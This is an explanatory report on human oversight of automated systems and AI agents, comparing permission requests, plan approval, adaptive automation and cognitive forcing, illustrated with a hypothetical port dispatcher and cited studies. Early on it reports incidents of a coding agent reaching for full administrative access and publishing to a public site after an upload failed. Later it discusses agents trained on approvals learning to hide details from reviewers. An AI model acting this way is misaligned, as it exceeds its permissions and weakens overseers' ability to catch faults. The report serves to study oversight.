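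| During: a permission request | One action, such as "send truck 4 down lane 7" | An action that is dangerous or has nothing to do with the task | Harm that builds up over many acceptable actions |
| After: the result | What has changed, such as the log of deliveries | Departures from the plan | Faults that leave no trace in the log; she also can't undo some of what she finds |

Coding agents often combine all three in one task. When Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its coding agent by default asked the user before running a command or changing a file. The agent can also present a plan for approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of approval in an Amazon product for building agents. In one, the user only confirms a proposed action, much as the port's dispatcher does. In the other, the user can change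 the details or add information before the action runs.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two incidents inside the company that show what a plan can leave out. In one, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the other, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A careful reviewer could have approved a plan for either task, because the goals were sound and the agent only chose the public site after the upload failed. An automated check stopped both actions. A permission request would have given a person the same chance to stop them.

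### What users do with the requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. The gap suggests that people treat plans as decisions and permission requests as interruptions, but neither figure measures how often users catch bad requests or plans. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and a port dispatcher who approved 98.75% of schedules could likewise be making no mistakes. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want to add something.

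People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than by approving each action.

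That reading is plausible, but other explanations also fit the records. Someone who no longer sees permission requests has to interrupt to stop anything, so a higher rate of interruptions doesn't prove closer watching. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who dislike the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

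Many users write standing rules to reduce the number of approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said that they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain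 extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If people behave as they say, they save their attention for the requests that matter most, and a high overall approval rate would be no cause for alarm.

### Tests with planted faults

People's own accounts can't settle whether they catch bad plans. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of people checking agents' programming work, distinguishes how careful people think they were, what they did to check, and whether they dealt with the defect. Surveys measure how careful people think they were, and usage records show part of what they did to check. Measuring whether they dealt with the defect requires faults that the experimenter knows about.

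Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers to do coding work with its agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what, and the command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check. The published totals allow a full comparison:

| | Tester rejected | Tester approved | Total |
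|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the automated check caught 89%. The testers rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they would have rejected about 16 if people and the check had missed commands independently. Having a person review those 116 commands would have raised the share of all commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. An approver who saw only a few difficult requests might do better than these testers, who saw every request.

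The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. At one schedule every 2 minutes, the port's dispatcher would reach 50 requests after an hour and 40 minutes. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click quickly get through more requests and so may have made up a larger share of the testers who reached 50.

People may do better at work than the testers did, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a mistake would have done them little harm. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, and the comparison leaves out how often the testers and the automated check stopped safe commands. Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested,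 compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen which method to use, and the two groups may have had different tasks.

#### When the fault is easy to read

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Each permission request described the action in plain language.

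The 34 people who reviewed actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. These rates are close to those of the hypothetical dispatcher. Most of the schedules that dispatcher rejected were good, because bad schedules are rare.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 decisions to make, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and they could understand each action without technical knowledge. They may also have approved some of the out-of-bounds actions deliberately. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task did not ask for but a traveller might welcome, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

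Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated requests by deciding in advance. Another 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, they blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, significantly fewer than the people who were asked about every action. The reason is unclear, but having set rules may have made them feel protected. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

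### Trusting a plan that reads well

Anthropic and Yan tested approval of single actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a whole plan. In the study, 248 people recruited online did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an old language model. The agent wrote a numbered plan and carried it out in a simulation. One group left everything to the agent, another approved or changed each action, a third could edit the plan, and a fourth did both.

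Three of the agent's first plans had flaws. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions. For each plan, people said whether they trusted it to produce a correct result. The "trusted" column below combines the answers of the 127 people who could not edit the plan, and the other figures are the share of correct results in each group.

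| Task | First plan | Trusted the plan | Agent alone | Approved actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 84% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 94% | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Sound | 86% | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
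| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

On average, people trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable, since the credit card plan usually worked anyway. But 84% of people trusted the currency plan, which never worked unless somebody edited it. Gaole He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look right.

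Involving people had no significant effect on the overall share of correct results. Editing the plans corrected a few currency exchanges but made some alarm settings wrong, though the original alarm plan was already correct. People who were more involved also found the work more demanding and were less confident in the outcome. Approving each action clearly helped only with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Even there, more than three-quarters of those who checked each action got a wrong result.

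This was a simulation with little at stake, and current agents write and follow plans far better than GPT-3.5 did, so the success rates don't carry over. The finding about trust may still apply, because newer models' wrong plans presumably read at least as well as GPT-3.5's did.

#### The plan as a guide to what the agent did

The trip to Japan shows the risk of checking only the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 and found that several reviewed finished work this way, treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent had done. One developer said that only the plan and the end result mattered and that nobody reads what the agent does in between.

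These developers had a better basis for judging a plan than the port's dispatcher. Many had drafted it together with the agent, asked why it proposed a particular structure, or written a key piece of code themselves to show what they wanted. They also split large tasks into small ones they could test separately. But their shortcut works only if the plan is good and the agent follows it, and Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how often the agents departed from the plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the runs that started from a plan with the highest rating still ended in a wrong result. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63% of people had doubts about whether agents do what they claim.

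The interviews also suggest why developers take this shortcut. They had only a superficial understanding of code they had not written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts too. If a port let its dispatcher ask for changes, she would have the same problem unless the screen marked what was different.

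Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at one company, and interviews can't establish how common the habit is. The interviews do show that approving a plan can replace later checks. A port that adds plan approval may gain less than it expects if its dispatcher then watches the trucks less closely.

### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using an agent erodes the abilities a person needs to oversee it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

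1. Overseeing an agent takes attention, a grasp of what it is doing and skill in the task itself.
2. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them. Users also have their own work to finish, so they approve requests to keep the agent going.
3. Because the agent does the work, users practise less and learn less about the task.
4. They become worse at judging plans and turn to shortcuts, such as trusting fluent explanations.
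5. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. Users then scrutinise them even less.

An AI agent trained on people's approvals might learn to write smoother summaries or leave out details that lead to questions, without anyone intending it. This problem goes beyond Bainbridge's ironies of automation, because an industrial controller does not learn from whether its operator objected.

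Researchers have measured some of these claims with AI agents, while others rest on evidence from elsewhere:

| Claim | Measured with AI agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People approve dangerous actions | Anthropic's testers approved 86% of them | Pilots and radiologists followed wrong suggestions |
| Checking declines during a session | The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% | People watching reliable gauges caught fewer faults |
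| Approvers understand the work less well | Only in developers' own accounts | People in a navigation task knew the facts but not what they meant |
| Approvers lose skill over months | Not in these studies | Doctors found fewer growths without AI after it had arrived |
| Training on approvals makes bad plans harder to spot | Not in these studies | People prefer chatbots that agree with them |

The claim in the paper's title therefore has less support than the claim that people approve things they should not. Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings that showed weaker connectivity between brain regions in people writing essays with a language model. That could mean the task was easier, and it doesn't show that the people had lost any ability. To test the central claim, researchers would have to repeatedly test the skills of people who supervise agents, as described for the dispatcher.

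#### Objections and replies

One objection is that the effects are small and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. They are right that the tasks differ, but the experienced users who interrupt more often may already be adapting. Nobody has tested whether these users catch more faults than beginners.

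Others expect better explanations, records and displays to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that an explanation only helps people who read it critically, and they fear that this ability is weakening. A tired person also needs rest, which a better display doesn't provide. Results from He and colleagues support this caution, since presenting plans clearly in numbered steps did not help people recognise the flawed ones.

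Agents may also become so reliable that nobody needs to watch them, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations require oversight now. They doubt that training on people's preferences will make agents that reliable, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

Anthropic's decision to replace most approvals with an automated check poses a more immediate challenge. Mitchell and colleagues accept such checks for properties that need no human judgement. A check would spare the dispatcher many routine requests, so she might have more attention for the rest. But by Mitchell and colleagues' own argument, she would also get less practice and might know less about the work when the check referred a problem to her.

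### The case for approval

Approval still has some value. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues put effort into plans because mistakes are easier to fix there than in finished code. One had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone after it made an important technical decision in one part of a project and a different one hours later. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22% of people wanted the agent to ask for permission each time. Anthropic made its automated check the default on most plans but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

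Stopping for approval also lets the agent learn what the user wants. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to ask for approval before an action. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Choosing between approaches gives the agent information it lacked, which clicking "approve" may not do.

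European law also relies on people being able to oversee AI. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee systems classed as high-risk must be able to understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so a port would have to check which date applies to its system.

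Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every plan, but it does require that the person be able to oversee the system. A port that gave its dispatcher an accept button but no independent way to learn about lane 7 would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the demands at each decision. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Anthropic argues that rules should not require approval of every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its test results support it.

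In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a design that depends on human decisions. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, instead of a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals. Some services could propose plans and others criticise them, and people would decide which to carry out. Developers could train a planning service on how well its plans work instead of on whether people accept them, which would break the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

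At the port, one service might draft three schedules and another might check them against the repair crews' log. The dispatcher would then have alternatives and a second opinion, which she lacks now. But the design keeps her in charge only if she can tell a good schedule from a bad one, and it works only if the checking service has information that the drafting service lacks.

### How agents differ from cockpits and plants

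An autopilot has a limited set of actions, and a pilot knows roughly what a normal descent looks like. An agent's plan can include almost any action its software permits, and there may be hundreds of reasonable ways to do the task, so the approver has no standard plan to compare it with. A step that looks odd may be a mistake or a method the approver has never seen. This probably makes faults harder to spot in an agent's plan than in a truck schedule, where every route must at least follow an open lane.

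An AI agent's faults also vary more than the port's. The port can list closed lanes, late containers and misplaced chemicals, and plant each of them in a trial. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do wrong, so catching all 29 planted faults is weaker evidence that an approver would catch the next one. Unlike the port's faults, some of an agent's may be deliberate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Google DeepMind expects attackers to wear approvers down with requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

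A person approving an agent's plan usually has time to check it, because most agents, unlike an aircraft in flight, can wait while the person reads, searches or asks a colleague. Many of their actions can also be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, though it relied on its own model to classify them and could not always tell real actions from tests. But people use agents to save time, so they may not take the time to check.

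The difference in ability is the most likely to grow. Operators of early automated plants could usually do the machine's job, though more slowly. An agent may be more expert than its user in the programming language, the law or the chemistry involved. Bainbridge's objection then applies fully, because the user has no basis for overruling the agent on technique. Users still know better than the agent what they asked for, what they would never permit and what has changed since the agent last checked. Yan's participants needed only that kind of knowledge to object to a public post about the user's trip. The Go developer could likewise say whether the new feature worked as intended, but could not vouch for the code.

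## Shifting the division of work as it goes on

So far the port's division of work has been fixed. The planner drafts all 240 schedules in a shift, and the dispatcher accepts or rejects them. The division could also change during the shift. In adaptive automation, the machine makes the change. For example, the system might prompt the dispatcher to draft a schedule whenever the yard was quiet. In adaptable automation, the person makes the change, so the dispatcher could press a button to draft the next schedule herself.

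A shift can also move only part of a task or change the task's form, as Morrison (1993) describes in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of papers from US Navy research. For example, the dispatcher might draft only the routes to crane 3, or the planner might announce changed routes aloud so that the dispatcher could keep watching the cameras.

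Shifting the division of work can take work away from a person who is too busy or give it back to a person who has lost touch with it. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* combines both purposes in the goal of keeping the person's workload within a suitable range, because too little work can do as much harm as too much. The dispatcher spends only 20 seconds of every 2 minutes reviewing schedules, so on a quiet day she probably needs work back more than relief.

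### What sets off a shift

An adaptable system waits for the person to act, but an adaptive one needs a trigger.

| Trigger | Example in the port | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Crane 3 breaks down, so the planner takes over all drafting | A list of events and a way to detect them | Nobody listed the event, or the dispatcher was coping without help |
| Measured performance | She accepts two planted bad schedules, so she has to draft the next one | A score that keeps up with the work | The score comes too late, or the shift feels like a punishment |
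| Bodily signals | Her heart rate suggests that she is overloaded | Sensors and a baseline for each person | A flight of stairs has the same effect on her heart |
| Model of workload | A program predicts from traffic and calls that she will be overloaded at 11:00 | A model that fits the job | The prediction ignores how she is actually doing |
| Timetable | She drafts one schedule every 40 minutes | A clock | The shift comes at a bad moment |

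An approver's performance is hard to use as a trigger for shifting work. Real misses surface too late, so the port would have to rely on planted schedules, and three a shift are too few to show how well she is doing at any given hour.

Findings conflict on whether bodily signals are a good trigger for shifting work between a person and a machine. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found the largest benefits when the person's state triggered the shift, smaller ones when an event did, and the smallest and least consistent when performance did. But Lagu, in *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, compared heart rate with performance as triggers and found far more errors in one of the heart-rate conditions. Lagu also found no strong evidence that the level of automation settled within 30 minutes, which matters because the person has to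 keep track of it.

### Ten minutes of manual work

The best-known evidence for giving work back comes from Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. As in the complacency experiments, people in a flight simulator had to catch gauge faults that a program missed while they did two other tasks by hand. They worked for three 30-minute sessions under one of three arrangements:

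- **No return:** the program looked after the gauges throughout.
- **Return for everyone:** each person took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, and then the program resumed. The researchers called this "model-based" because it followed a prediction that monitoring would be poor by then. In practice it was a timetable.
- **Return if needed:** only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took over the gauges.

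During the first 40 minutes, everyone caught few of the faults that the automation missed. After ten minutes of manual work, people in the two groups that had taken over caught significantly more than people who had never done so.

A 1993 paper in Morrison's collection, by the same three researchers and Brian Hilburn, gives figures for what is apparently the same experiment. The 18 people, none of them pilots, caught about 35% of the faults that the automation missed in the first 40 minutes. The paper puts the later benefit at "about 62%", which could mean that people then caught 62% of these faults, or that their catch rate rose by 62%, from 35% to about 57%. Either way, they still missed roughly four in ten. In a related experiment, people who monitored the gauges entirely by hand caught over 75% of faults.

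The benefit was visible over the next 40 minutes, but it faded. According to another paper in the collection, detection declined after the manual period about as fast as it had at the start, so the manual work seems to have reset the decline without slowing it. In a follow-up, people took over the gauges twice, 40 and 70 minutes into the experiment, and their overall catch rate after the first return stayed above its earlier level. That is encouraging, but two returns are too few to show that the method would work for an eight-hour shift. Experienced pilots also benefited from a single return, although they caught more faults than non-pilots to begin with.

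The two kinds of return worked about equally well, but with catch rates around 35%, most people in the "if needed" group probably fell short of the standard and got the same treatment as everyone else. The result is therefore weak evidence that the port needn't measure performance.

It is also unclear why the return to manual control helped. Ten minutes of finding every fault by hand could have refreshed people's understanding of the gauges, reminded them how often faults occur, or just broken the monotony. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need one group that was reminded how often faults occur and another that did something unrelated for ten minutes.

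In a later experiment, Jones (2007), *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, half of 54 students worked by hand for repeated five-minute periods, separated by about 20 minutes of automation. They caught more faults and responded faster while working by hand, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed. The manual periods may have been too short, or the experiment could have missed a modest lasting benefit because each group had only nine students at each of three levels of reliability.

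### Which work to shift, and for how long

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied both the level of automation and how much of the time it was on. People did a control task while watching a separate gauge. The computer helped with the control task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and people did it by hand for the rest. Other conditions were fully manual or fully automated.

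The level of automation mainly affected the control task. People performed best with low-level automation. They were more aware of the situation with intermediate levels, but this did not improve their performance or lower their workload. The share of time spent under automation mainly affected workload and monitoring. People found the control task less demanding and monitored the separate gauge better when the automation was on for longer.

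This seems to contradict the manual-return experiment, in which working by hand improved monitoring, but people were monitoring different things in the two experiments. In the manual-return experiment, they watched for failures in the program that had taken over their task. In Kaber and Endsley's, they needed spare attention to watch the second gauge, which was unrelated to the automation. The port's dispatcher has to do both kinds of monitoring. Drafting schedules may make her better at judging the planner's, but while she drafts, she is less likely to notice a repair crew on camera or take in what the crew says on the radio.

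The best level of automation and the best timing can't be chosen separately either. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a study of thirty people on the same question, found the best overall performance at the level called Batch Processing, where the person decides what to do and the computer carries it out. Automation all the time was the best timing overall, but not for Batch Processing.

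#### Comparing the four stages

Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, tested which stage of work benefits most from automation that switches on and off. Forty students moved a small window over a mostly hidden radar display to find simulated aircraft and clear them for landing. They also monitored a gauge. The computer began helping with the aircraft when a student's gauge monitoring fell well below the average from training, and stopped when it rose well above that average. A different group of eight students had help with each stage, and another eight worked by hand throughout.

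| Stage | What the computer did when switched on | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Moved the window around the display | Better gauge monitoring than with help in analysis |
| Information analysis | Listed each aircraft's speed, distance and risk of collision | Poorer gauge monitoring and few shifts |
| Decision | Listed the aircraft in order of priority | No clear advantage over the other stages |
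| Action implementation | Issued the clearance without a second click | Signs of the best aircraft handling, and better gauge monitoring than with help in analysis |

Students who sometimes had help carrying out actions also did better during their manual periods than students who always worked by hand, though only in the second of two sessions. Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt better to changes in who gathers information and carries out actions than to changes in who analyzes the information and makes decisions.

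Students who had help gathering information or carrying out actions saw five aircraft at a time, while the others saw six. The researchers chose these numbers to balance the workload, based on ratings by four people in a pilot test. Some of the apparent advantage could therefore come from having fewer aircraft to handle.

The experiment also shows how a sensible trigger can go wrong. Help was supposed to free students to watch the gauge, but the table of aircraft data gave them more to read. A student who fell behind got the table, monitored the gauge even less well, and so rarely met the standard for returning to manual work. Similarly, if the port sent a struggling dispatcher three extra forecasts until her catch rate recovered, the extra reading could keep it from recovering.

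Drafting a schedule is mostly analysis and decision-making, the stages people adapted to less well. The dispatcher could still draft some schedules, but she may need more time to adjust than if she only took over sending routes to the trucks.

### Calling a play

A person can also change the division of work by delegating more or less of it. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that people should be able to delegate to machines much as they do to human staff. A manager may give an experienced employee only a goal, but give a new employee detailed instructions.

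Miller and Parasuraman base their design on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls the name of a play, and the players, who all know it, work out the details on the field. For this to work with a machine, both sides need the same breakdown of tasks into smaller tasks. At the port, "clear crane 3" might break down into choosing trucks, choosing lanes and returning the trucks to their usual cranes. The dispatcher could use it like this:

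1. She calls "clear crane 3".
2. She sets the details she cares about: use at most four trucks, keep out of lane 7 and finish by noon.
3. The planner fills in everything else and shows her the result.
4. She starts the play, or changes a detail and gets a new version.

She might set only the deadline on a busy day and choose all four trucks and their routes on a quiet one. Miller and Parasuraman therefore redefine a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions across the tasks, which describes the port better than calling all of it "level 5".

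Calling a play also gives the planner information. Telling it to "keep out of lane 7" would prevent the bad schedule that she would otherwise have to catch when approving the plan. But she can only give that instruction if she has heard that the lane is closed, and calling a familiar play that usually works could become as routine as pressing "accept".

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple playbook in a game of capture the flag. People supervised up to eight simulated robots against an opposing team of the same size. They used plays, steered the robots point by point, or could do both. In one of three experiments, people performed best when they could do both, though their workload was slightly higher. In another, having both options helped people who supervised four robots but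 not those who supervised eight. The dispatcher has 12 trucks, so this result is a reason not to expect her to adjust every detail. The experiments measured how well people played the game, but a team can win often even if its supervisor is not good at spotting a faulty play.

### Surprise, confusion and extra work

Shifting the division of work during a task seems to help on average. In Johnson's meta-analysis, it improved task performance by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and safety-related measures, such as awareness and recovery from failures, by 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55). It reduced workload by 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75).

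These averages don't isolate the benefit of shifting work. The comparison groups had either fixed automation or none, so some of the gain may come from automation itself. The pooled studies also include both adaptive and adaptable systems. The averages are better evidence that a port can shift work without doing harm than that it should shift work.

Shifting tasks between a person and the automation can do harm if the person misses a shift or is unsure who is in charge. Suppose the planner takes over crane 3 at 10:58 because traffic is heavy, and stops at 11:04 because traffic has eased. If the dispatcher misses the second change, nobody is scheduling trucks for crane 3, though both screens may look normal. Johnson notes that people can fail to step in because they expect the automation to do so, and describes users who began to distrust a system that changed modes too often or for no clear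 reason. Showing who has each task and why it moved seems to help.

Handing over control takes effort. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* describes penalties whenever a person takes, gives up or resumes manual control, and considers them a problem for any long-term strategy of switching back and forth. The penalties seem to depend on how often control switches. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss when people took back a task after ten minutes. Hilburn and colleagues, in another paper in Morrison's collection, studied a joystick task that switched between manual and automatic control 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes. In their preliminary analysis, people did worse on all three measures when control switched more often. The port's schedule changes every 2 minutes, so a system that could reassign the drafting at each change would switch far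 too often.

Shifting the division of work can also add work when the operator is busiest. A dispatcher who is already behind has to notice the shift, find out what has been done and resume the task. Adaptable automation avoids the surprise, but she then has to decide when to shift the work, even when she has no time to do so.

#### Who should decide?

In half the sessions of Hilburn and colleagues' experiment, people decided when to switch. In the other half, the computer switched, after a warning, in a pattern copied from another person's sessions. Shifting had a slight downside in both cases, but a smaller one when people decided for themselves. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, however, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues compared letting people decide with a system that switched according to people's brain signals. The only significant difference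 was that people who did the switching themselves reported a higher workload.

*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* proposes a compromise in which the system shifts the work by default, but the person can overrule it if she sees the need and has time. This arrangement improved performance in a simulated robotic-arm task. For the port, it seems the safest way to relieve a busy dispatcher, since she doesn't have to do anything to get help. It is less suitable for giving work back to her, because she may always decline it and so get no practice.

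### Twelve schedules by hand

Suppose the port has the dispatcher build one schedule in 20 by hand. That is 12 in a shift, or one every 40 minutes. At 5 minutes each, they take an hour, or 12.5% of her time. She already spends 17% of it on reviews and 30% on calls and other tasks, so she would be busy about 59% of the time, below the 70% limit.

The average doesn't show that new schedules keep arriving while she drafts, because the planner produces one every 2 minutes. If she starts at 10:00, two more arrive before she finishes at 10:05, which adds up to 24 over a shift. She can't review them properly while she is drafting. The port could pause the planner and leave the trucks on the last schedule she accepted, provided it is safe to follow for that long. The trucks will also have moved by the time she finishes, so she has to plan from where they will be at 10:05. This is good practice at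 projection, but it is harder than copying positions from a screen.

What does the port get for the hour?

**Better checking afterwards** is possible but doubtful. Ten minutes of manual work helped people for a while in the 1996 experiment, but five minutes did not in Jones's. People in the 1996 experiment also practised finding faults, which is what they were tested on, while the dispatcher would practise drafting. She could draft two schedules in a row every 80 minutes, which would still take an hour of her shift but give her ten minutes of practice at a time. If the benefit faded within 40 minutes, as it seemed to in the simulator, she would spend about half the shift without it. Drafting for ten minutes every 40 minutes would avoid this gap, but it would take two hours and raise her busy time to about 72%.

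The direct benefit, **fewer bad schedules**, is small. She makes only 5% of schedules by hand, so on average she replaces 0.15 of the three bad ones in a shift, which helps only if she does better than the planner. The larger potential benefit is finding errors that persist. If she has to confirm every lane with the cameras and the repair crews before drafting, instead of relying on the planner's map, she should discover a closed lane within about 40 minutes.

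**Retained skill** is the most plausible benefit, because doctors' results seemed to decline quickly after they began working with AI. But Johnson found no study of adaptive automation that measured skill over the long term. Only two studies tested how well people worked by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline. In a 2023 paper on safety-critical systems, Bertheussen, Vatn and colleagues also weigh the potential of adaptive automation against deskilling, complacency and lost awareness. Building single schedules is only part of taking over, because a dispatcher whose planner has failed must route all 12 trucks continuously, perhaps for hours.

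The timing of the practice affects what she learns. If the times are fixed, she will sometimes have to make a schedule while two ships are arriving, but if she can postpone practice freely, she will only ever practise when the yard is quiet. The port could give her a 20-minute window to start, and have her practise for busy conditions in a simulator, where mistakes won't strand real trucks.

It could also test whether the hour is worth it by planting bad schedules in shifts with and without hand-drafting and comparing how often she catches them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in her catch rate from 60% to 80%, it would need about 82 planted schedules in each kind of shift. At three per shift, that takes 28 shifts of each kind.

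## Redesigning the approval itself

Drafting 12 schedules by hand takes an hour of the dispatcher's shift, and she still has to accept or reject the planner's other schedules. The port could also redesign the approval step so that she either has to work on a schedule before accepting it or has less to check in each one.

### The person plans and the machine checks

A critiquing system reverses the usual roles by having a person work out a solution and a program look for faults in it. A 2003 report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes programs that take the problem and the person's partial or finished solution as input and produce a critique. These programs can work with limited knowledge because they don't have to solve the whole problem. At the port, a program with only a list of closed lanes could flag a route down lane 7, even though it couldn't write a schedule.

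Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested a critiquing system with medical technologists identifying antibodies. Across four cases, technologists who used it made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than a group without help (*p* < 0.000005). But because that group had no help, the experiment doesn't show that people do better when they plan and receive criticism than when they approve a machine's answer.

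The reversal should matter most when the program's information is incomplete. A planner with no record of the closure offers the dispatcher a route down lane 7. If the same program only criticised her schedules, it might flag her detour around the lane as too long, and she could dismiss the criticism because she knows why she chose the detour. The risk of a bad plan would be greater if she hadn't heard about the closure either, because she might draw a route down lane 7, get no criticism and take that as confirmation.

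The dispatcher takes 5 minutes to write a schedule, so she could write at most 96 in a shift and can't replace the planner. But the planner could criticise the 12 schedules she drafts anyway. Any disagreement about lane 7 would show that either she or the map was out of date.

### Making the approver think first

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people stop and think before they can accept a machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues want developers of AI agents to build in these features at strategic points.

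*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forcing designs. The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In some conditions, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion, depending on the design.

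| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

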